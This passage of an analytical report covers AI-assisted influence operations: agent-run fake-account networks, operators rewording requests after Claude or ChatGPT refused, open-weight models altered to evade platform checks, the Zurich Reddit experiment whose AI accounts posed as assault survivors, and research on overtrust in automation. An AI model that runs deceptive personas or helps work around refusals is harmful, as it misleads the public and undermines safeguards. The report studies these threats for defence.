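Operators report on how well an operation went when it ends or when they seek their next payment. These reports make up a surprising share of their AI use. In 2025, according to GBH, Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their work for their superiors. The "Dark Clark" operators used it mostly for internal reports and less for fake documents and audio scripts. Linvill compares them to office workers who use AI to save effort, and notes that the operators' use of it helped to expose them.

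These reports are valuable evidence of what operators were trying to do, but a poor guide to what they achieved. OpenAI found that the Russian operatives had sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused. Subordinates have a reason to exaggerate, and a model will write a confident summary of a weak month if the user supplies the claimed achievements.

The Malaysian platform's dashboard displayed the views and likes that its fake accounts produced for each client or target. A setting determined how many artificial views to produce, and in one request the user wanted a million for the sitting prime minister's account. Clients who judge the service by the dashboard are therefore relying on numbers that the seller can set. Anthropic could not verify the figures, some of which ran into the millions.

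Operations still need people at this stage, mainly because someone has to be accountable to whoever is paying. In the MEK-linked operation, correctors and managers reviewed content, and a committee had to approve it. These reviews slow an operation down, but an organisation that cares about its political line may be unwilling to give them up.

### From writing aid to agents that run accounts

The cases also differ in how often a person has to step in. The Kenyan operator opened a session, supplied the topic and hashtags, and asked for exactly 50 posts. In Bangladesh, one program made the requests and another scheduled finished videos on YouTube weeks ahead, so the work continued with little supervision. The MEK-linked group shared an agent called "Viktor", whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One member also loaded the movement's founding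 doctrine for the others to reuse. The agent could keep producing material in the movement's style without a person directing each session.

In September 2026, a New York Times investigation described a further step, in which agents opened and ran the accounts themselves. The Jerusalem Post (2026) recounts that groups in China, Iran and Israel built the agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of agents created networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials traced the work to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The officials said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an online campaign, including coordinating its messages. Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) reports that the Iranian network posed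 as Americans.

One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The investigation found that IntelEye operated about 1,000 AI-run accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had used the Chinese model DeepSeek for defensive research, to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse.

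Posting on both sides could have been a test, but it could also have been an attempt to inflame an argument or build up accounts for later use, and the posts alone are not enough to tell which. Even a test would have placed fake participants in a real political debate without the other participants' knowledge.

According to Sellek, IntelEye itself bought the 10,000 existing accounts it gave the agents, and only about 1,000 of them worked. The agents then commented on posts to increase engagement, but Sellek says they had little success. IsraelInfo's *NYT* summary of the investigation likewise calls these first attempts still crude.

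Schroeder and colleagues had not clearly seen autonomous swarms at scale as of October 2026. Whether these agents count as such swarms depends on how much they coordinated and adapted among themselves. The officials' description suggests some coordination, but a group of agents can open a thousand accounts and post from them by following a plan that a person wrote, without learning from one another.

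In earlier operations, a model wrote a batch of comments and a person or simple script posted them. An agent can also read a thread, choose where to comment and reply to responses. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, expects agent-led campaigns to become more common, partly because agents can behave more like human users. If they do, operators will need fewer people for the tedious work of maintaining fake personas. Operators will still have to choose the cause, pay for the campaign and find an audience, because the accounts cannot attract one by themselves.

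### Where models refused

Claude and ChatGPT refused some of the operators' requests, mostly the ones aimed at particular people. Claude would not help the radio operation name real people as militants, which the operator wanted to do to get the security forces to act against them. The operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom the data-centre group also wanted to harass. When the second Chinese group in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring online opinion, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

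The refusals did much less to stop whole operations. In Malaysia, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and objected to language that evoked psychological warfare. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the radio station's staff assessments, the manager gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

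These cases may understate the effect of refusals. Somebody who gives up after the first refusal never builds an operation for Anthropic to report, so the reported cases mostly involve people who persisted. Even in the radio case, the refusal did some good, because an accusation from an anonymous source that names nobody is less dangerous than a list of names.

Most of the work in an influence operation looks ordinary, which makes abuse hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. Translators at Sputnik and at a legitimate news agency may send almost the same request. The purpose often becomes clear only when an investigator connects many sessions, and by then the model has already done some of the work.

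Operators can also change the models they use. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that Chinese covert operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. The two groups in its June report used ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI could not determine why. The US officials said that developers in the campaigns the New York Times investigated had altered such open-weight models so that their agents could get past platforms' checks for real users.

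## How far AI-assisted operations reach

Operators exaggerate their results, so investigators need an outside measure of how far a campaign got. Most of them use the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, reasoned that outsiders can rarely observe changes of opinion while an operation is running, but can watch its material pass from one community to another. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry its message to a new audience. The categories rise as follows:

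1. The material stays in one community on one platform. In 2017, a Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes accusing protesters of being fake, and activity fell to zero within a couple of hours.
2. The material either reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any. A pro-Chinese spam network had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts.
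3. The material reaches new communities on several platforms. Few operations stay here for long, because a story that spreads this widely soon attracts reporters.
4. Mainstream media pick it up. In January 2017, the Los Angeles Times embedded tweets from two St Petersburg troll-farm accounts in an article about Starbucks offering jobs to refugees.
5. A politician or celebrity repeats it. JD Vance repeated a fabricated story from the Russian campaign Storm-1516, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).
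6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. In 2016, Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee, and the release of its emails led the committee's chair to resign.

A rating describes an operation at one moment, so it can later rise or fall. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the scale, and most of the AI-assisted operations they rated in 2026 are in its lower half. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another operation, a Chinese one that posted comments and cartoons about American trade policy.

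| Category | Operations | Widest reach that investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan political posts; Chinese posts on tariffs | One platform, with little or no response from real users |
| Two | LKM Company's news sites; Malaysian election platform; MEK-linked network | Their own sites, accounts and media outlets |
| Three | Iranian planning offices; Bangladeshi fake news; Emirates-linked network; International Burke Institute | Several platforms, including Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
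| Four | Radio in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets |

Some of these ratings look too high. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's definitions would make that a Category Two. The radio operation's Category Four rating also needs careful interpretation. Wagner created the station, so the operation was planting its material there and broke out only when other local outlets carried it.

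### Text is cheap and audiences are not

LKM Company's thousands of articles drew hardly any response, while the radio operation in Bangui broadcast every day. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content, through radio and global television. It did not rate the four Russian state-media users, whose work ranged from copy read on air to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

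AI has made text nearly free, but influence operations have not gained much larger audiences, which suggests that a shortage of writers was not what held them back. Operators seem to understand this. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes an internal report in which staff at a Chinese contractor studied Facebook's groups, recommendations and advertising tools. They planned to combine unpaid posts with advertisements and to keep testing topics, formats and audiences.

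Storm-1516 shows what a campaign can do once it has distribution. Its operators invent a story, place it online and use social media influencers to spread it to communities that are likely to believe it. Clemson University researchers, whose work Jackson and Hendrix present, tracked 11 such stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. Each contained a word that people had hardly ever used about him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could measure what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained that word. On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about him in the week after it appeared.

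That is a large share for an invented story, but a keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk it. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, which probably favours successful ones.

### Reach is not effect

News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the St Petersburg troll farm between 2015 and 2017, a period that included the 2016 US election campaign. In such totals, someone who scrolled past one post counts the same as someone who read hundreds. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the operation on that platform, so the average user in that 1% saw more than 200 times as much of it as the average user outside it. The same research detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

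Even visible action can be hard to interpret. In May 2016, the troll farm secretly organised two opposing rallies at an Islamic cultural centre in Houston. Nimmo at first considered this a success, then noticed that fewer than a dozen people had come to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to oppose it. Nobody was hurt. Outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers were pleased with the turnout or disappointed by the calm.

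SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what it would probably have been without the operation. Limiting the test to behaviour seems too strict, since changes in belief matter too. But the comparison is essential, because everyone who shared the yacht story might otherwise have shared another story against Zelenskyy that week.

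An operation's reach can matter even if it persuades no one. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, points out that policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what people believe. An operation could then influence a vote on aid to Ukraine without changing any citizen's mind, though the 8% figure does not show that this happened.

### Which way the published cases mislead

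The cases that AI companies publish are a biased sample, and most of the biases make operations look less effective than they are.

A company sees only what people do with its own models. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Companies don't see operators who run open-weight models privately, so their reports certainly understate the number of operations. The reports probably also understate how skilled operators are, because a careful operator has good reason to avoid a product that its owner monitors.

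Catching operations early lowers their apparent reach. Anthropic removed LKM Company's account before the sites could build an audience, so their Category Two rating is weak evidence of the reach they might have had. Anthropic also could not identify all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos or find out how many real people engaged with the MEK-linked accounts, and untraced audiences don't count towards a rating.

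*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that want to go viral, but works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. The Emirates-linked operator's UN testimony, for example, could succeed with an audience of a few dozen people and still get a low rating.

Other biases make operations look more effective than they are. Anthropic published its most notable cases, so the typical operation is probably smaller and cruder. Operations with a large public presence are also easier to find. The radio case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that had investigated the station.

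The companies' interests could make the threat look larger or smaller than it is. A developer benefits from showing that the threat is serious, and also from showing that it stopped the threat in time. OpenAI had a further stake in the data-centre case because the posts attacked the construction of AI infrastructure.

The published cases probably understate how far AI-assisted operations reach, but nobody knows by how much. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt calls for AI companies to report regularly, as social media companies do. Regular reports would help outsiders follow changes over time, but they would not reveal operations that use private models.

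### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems because the researchers could collect nearly everything published by DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. From September 20, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The switch is easy to date because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named GPT-3 and others that described the political slant the operators had requested.

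The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both kinds substantially increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

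In an experiment reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), 24.4% of people who had not read an article about a propaganda claim agreed with it. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read a version written by GPT-3.

AI let DC Weekly publish more with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. However, the study does not compare GPT-3 with the operation's own writers, because the earlier articles were partisan journalism that the site had stolen. The site also changed its sources when it adopted AI, and the researchers cannot rule out other changes they did not see.

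They also report that the site's coverage became broader, but their main measure of this is weaker. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, and then calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that concerns topic i. The score is zero for an article about a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But it is an average over individual articles, so a site could cover a thousand topics and still score zero if each article covered only one. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth, because operators who had a model to add the slant no longer had to look for articles that already had it.

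Most of this material was rewritten articles, which made DC Weekly look like a real newspaper to anyone who checked. The site also helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including the one about Zelenskyy's yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated. The yacht story still depended on people sharing it to spread. The study does not measure how many people read the rest of the site.

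AI may have helped the operators of the fake newspaper DC Weekly more after the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 than before. Within months, several near-identical sites had appeared, posing as local papers in other American cities. If AI let the operators fill these sites with articles at almost no cost, exposure would have done them less damage.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

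Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion for others to argue against and can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

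According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Some comments came from a generic version of the AI and some from a version trained on the forum's style. A third version tailored its arguments to details it inferred from the user's Reddit history, such as age, gender and politics. The researchers put the success rate at 18% for the personalised version and 17% for the generic one, compared with about 3% for human users.

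The 137 deltas from 1,783 comments work out to 7.7%, less than half of either rate, so the percentages must exclude many comments or count something other than comments. The human comparison is also rough, because ordinary users choose their own threads and many may put little effort into a reply.

The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another said it had been a surrogate mother. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, examines such identity claims alongside the accounts' rhetoric. Users may have awarded some deltas more for invented experience than for argument, so the deltas are weak evidence of how well the AI reasoned.

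The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data, although the forum bans undisclosed bots. In the system prompt, they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but said its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. After the backlash, the researchers decided not to publish.

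The claim that AI did three to six times better than people deserves little weight without a full account of the methods. The experiment shows that AI accounts can take part in a live forum for months, apparently without users noticing, and get some users to say publicly that their view has changed. It is much weaker evidence about reach, because everyone the accounts answered had asked for counterarguments.

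### Faking a consensus

The evidence so far concerns whether a message persuades the people who see it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, whose article *Science* published in 2026, describe a danger that does not depend on any single persuasive message. Besides coordinating and adapting, the agents in such a swarm keep lasting identities, vary their voices, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Their argument runs as follows:

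1. A swarm can produce many voices that seem independent of one another.
2. People who meet these voices in different places conclude that most others hold the swarm's view.
3. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, more than to evidence.
4. Opinion therefore moves even if every individual post is forgettable.

A few fake accounts can reverse the apparent majority in a small discussion. Suppose 20 people in a neighbourhood forum discuss basic income, with 8 in favour and 12 against. Five fake supporters would make it look like 13 to 12 in favour. The number of fakes has to exceed the gap between the two real sides, so the same split among 20,000 people would take more than 4,000. Swarms of fake accounts should therefore be most dangerous in small communities and on obscure subjects, where few real people comment.

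The Reddit accounts passed as independent voices, at least individually. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, a contractor's analysis of accounts on X, finds that Russian and Chinese operations are moving from flooding towards accounts that behave more like people. But keeping hundreds of accounts from resembling one another is harder. On June 4, 2026, the Emirates-linked network posted near-identical graphics under a single hashtag, much like LKM Company's duplicate articles. A well-designed swarm would avoid such mistakes, but these operators made them even though they already had capable models.

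New accounts have few followers, so a swarm of AI agents has the same trouble reaching people as a fake newspaper does. Agents can get around this by replying in busy threads, where an audience already exists. Schroeder and colleagues add that agents can like one another's posts so that platforms show them more widely. How well this works depends on how a platform ranks posts and removes accounts, so the researchers present the harms as conditional, and most likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and do little to verify their origin.

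The claim that people follow their peers more than evidence is the weakest step in the argument. In the British chatbot experiments, facts persuaded people more than being told that similar people agreed. The experiments did not test the claim directly, since a chatbot's remark about other people is much less vivid than dozens of apparent neighbours agreeing, but they make it doubtful that apparent agreement is generally more persuasive than evidence.

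Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to improve by running millions of small experiments and copying whatever works. But likes and replies are much easier to observe than beliefs, so a swarm that maximises likes might just learn to please people who already agree with its message.

One explanation for the troll farm's weak results in 2016 is that human operators were slow and expensive. The concentration of its audience suggests another, that most of its material went to a small group of people. Faster writing would not have widened that audience, but agents that can enter new communities and hold conversations there might. This is the strongest reason to think that swarms of such agents could do better than earlier operations.

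Swarms could also do damage without faking a consensus. They could harass a journalist until she stops writing, and people who know swarms exist may start to dismiss real opponents as bots. An operator might welcome exposure because it makes people more suspicious.

Investigators of current operations see plenty of activity but little sign of influence, which supports DiResta's doubts about how such operations affect public opinion. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful breakout in its two Chinese cases, and Anthropic concluded that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. Graphika cites a January 2023 forecast that AI would bring more operators and more outsourcing. The lone operator in rural Bangladesh and the French advertising agency fit that forecast well, but neither reached much of an audience.

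These findings do not refute Schroeder and colleagues, who mostly describe what swarms could do, while the threat reports describe operations that used models mainly for writing and office work. A successful fake consensus would also be hard to distinguish from real public opinion, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it first appears. It is still some evidence, because investigators have exposed many coordinated networks, and a swarm large enough to sway a national debate would leave thousands of accounts for them to find, though one that swayed only a few local forums would leave far fewer.

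## Why people trust automated output more than it deserves

The company behind a popular chatbot usually already has an audience that believes the chatbot, while someone who runs a fake newspaper has to find readers and then get them to believe it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day.

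Researchers began studying why people accept a machine's output long before chatbots existed, mostly in aircraft, ships and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the term "misuse" for cases where people rely on automation too much, and so stop watching it or make worse decisions. They used "disuse" for cases where people neglect automation that would have helped.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, especially when designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose an engine develops a fault on one flight in 1,000. An alarm that catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of healthy flights will give about ten false alarms for each real fault. Pilots who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will probably ignore a real warning too.

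*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. In one example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Workers at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

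Overtrust often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag, even when other evidence shows the system is wrong. Most experiments measure whether people follow wrong advice, because planting a wrong answer is easier than studying what people failed to notice.

### Measuring reliance

The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts, captures only one kind of mistake. A fuller description needs two more numbers:

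Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Calibration gap = believed accuracy − actual accuracy

Suppose the voter in Florida asks her assistant 100 factual questions and it answers 80 correctly. She decides each time whether to accept the answer.

| Assistant's answer | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

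Her over-reliance rate is 14/20, or 70%, and her under-reliance rate is 12/80, or 15%. If she believes the assistant is right 90% of the time, her calibration gap is 10 percentage points.

She accepts too many of the assistant's wrong answers and rejects too many of its right ones. Telling her to trust it less would probably reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. Even if she knew its exact average accuracy, she would not know which 20 answers were wrong.

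Rejecting an answer also helps only if she can find a better one. If she works out the 18 rejected answers herself and gets half right, she ends up with 77 correct (68 + 9), compared with 80 if she had accepted everything.

### Doctors and simulated drone strikes

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether expertise and training protect people from bad advice. They studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual reference material. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

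Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed recommendations also reduced the share of leading diagnoses that were correct from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, they lost about 28 points on the cases with bad advice.

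The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that addresses this problem. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below the baseline.

People also follow a machine's advice when it is worthless and they imagine that lives are at stake. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Merced, asked participants to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, hear a robot's opinion, keep or change their answer, and decide whether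 to fire a missile.

The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

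Murray's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* reports that before the task, the researchers showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Participants said they took the decisions seriously, so indifference is unlikely to explain their excessive trust in the AI.

Participants had almost no way of discovering that the robot's advice was random. They never learned whether their answers were correct. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty, but this clue was very weak. Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time disagree in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), or about five rounds in 12, and the robot disagreed in about six.

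The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. Online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Changing their answers made sense given that belief, but nothing they had seen the robot do supported it. Several things could have led them to believe it.

### Saved effort

Accepting an answer is easier than checking it. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

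In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could ask GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those who could ask for help opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 79.8% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the right ones.

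The first figure overstates the AI's influence, because the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Accuracy is a better measure of that influence. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with AI solved 71.0% when it was primed to be right and 31.5% when it was primed to be wrong. These figures include puzzles for which they never opened the chat. People with AI were also 11.7 percentage points more confident than those without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

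Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of thinking for oneself. They contrast it with using a calculator for a sum while still thinking through the problem. The difference may matter for learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. The paper does not attribute such a loss to calculators. Students who learn less will also find it harder to catch the next mistake.

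The best way to test the effort explanation is to reward people for making the effort. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Many people could evidently spot the errors when they had a reason to look, though participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because they received the money and the feedback together, and feedback also reveals that the AI makes mistakes, the experiment cannot separate reluctance to think from ignorance of the risk.

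Hurrying people did not make them rely on the AI more, so saving effort is only part of the explanation. In the second experiment, participants with a 30-second limit per puzzle opened the chat slightly less often than those without a limit and accepted about the same share of wrong answers (72.3% compared with 74.6%). But consulting a chatbot also takes time, which may have hidden any effect of time pressure.

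*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They therefore rely on it most when they are least likely to catch an error.

An answer from an AI can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. But the AI in that study was almost always wrong, so the result may not apply to one that is usually right.

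### Fluent and confident wording

Users who don't know the answer to a question have to judge a model's answer partly by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works by showing 301 participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asking how likely the answer was to be right.

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell good answers from bad. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a participant's rating would be higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, would be higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The "calibration gap" that Steyvers and colleagues report is the difference between people's confidence and these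 internal probabilities, whereas the gap in the voter's example is between belief and actual accuracy.

To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers had the models produce explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths. Participants trusted answers most when they came with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". Trusting confident wording more is sensible if the wording reflects the chance that the answer is right, but a model can sound sure of a wrong answer.

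Explanation length was more clearly misleading. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence, yet longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong. For one model, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People who can talk about a subject at length usually know something about it, but a model can produce a fluent paragraph in support of almost anything, so the length of its explanation is a poor clue to whether its answer is right.

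The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. That would narrow the gap between trust and accuracy, but the length of an answer would still be no better a guide to whether it is wrong.

### Past success

A system that is usually right earns trust, and people may then check it less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

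| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. The study does not show how much the ten early successes contributed, because no group saw mistakes from the start.

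Repeated success can make people check an automated system less. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call home to find out whether it had worked, but only by missing something more entertaining, such as a jungle trip. The robot failed after a run of successful feedings. Each success makes the next call seem less worthwhile, and people who have stopped calling won't find out when the robot fails.

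People can also come to think better of a chatbot without much evidence that it is right. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose from session to session, as did their willingness to take its advice. They had little time to find out whether the advice worked, so much of the increase may have come from familiarity with the chatbot rather than from seeing its advice succeed.

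### The belief that machines are neutral

People may also trust a machine because they assume it is impartial. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) changed only the supposed source of a piece of advice to isolate the effect of such beliefs. They found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This held for estimates about an image, forecasts of songs' popularity, and predictions of romantic attraction.

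The experiments show that the label matters, but they don't show that perceived neutrality is the reason. Participants may have expected an algorithm to be better at forecasting. Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they believe they are talking to an AI could also have either explanation.

The advantage also depends on the subject. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, gave participants ethical advice from either a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

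People seem to trust machines most on questions that look factual, and many political questions look factual but are only partly so. The cost of a basic income sounds like arithmetic, but the total depends on which taxes, savings and employment effects someone decides to include. A user who would reject a chatbot's moral advice might accept its cost estimate without noticing those choices.

### Social warmth

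A chatbot that remembers its users and sounds friendly might win more trust than it deserves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists overestimating a system's abilities among the main risks of presenting it as humanlike. However, it notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause cognitive surrender.

The drone experiment tested such cues directly. Online participants saw a humanlike robot with gestures and facial expressions, a box-like machine that spoke in the same way, or the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. When the machine disagreed with them, participants changed their identifications in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of cases respectively. Conversation made a small difference, and a human face and body had no detectable further effect. People may expect machines to do well at image recognition, so warmth could matter more for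 personal advice.

In a study of personal advice, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with a memory of earlier sessions, one with a profile of them from a survey, or one with no information about them. People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness grew over five days at about the same rate in every group.

At the end, participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. They believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Personalisation did not make them accept more of the impossible suggestions. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this comparison was exploratory.

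After the first session, both groups with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the group with the ordinary one, perhaps because an unfamiliar chatbot that seems to know you is unsettling. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

Warmth has the least evidence of these causes, at least over a few days. Longer use might still change whom people ask for advice. After the study, participants were more comfortable seeking advice from a chatbot than from friends or experts, and in two of the three groups their comfort with asking people had fallen. Friends and experts could often catch a chatbot's mistake. But every participant had used a chatbot, so the study had no comparison group of people who had not.

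### When people reject good advice

Trusting automated output too little is also a well-documented mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

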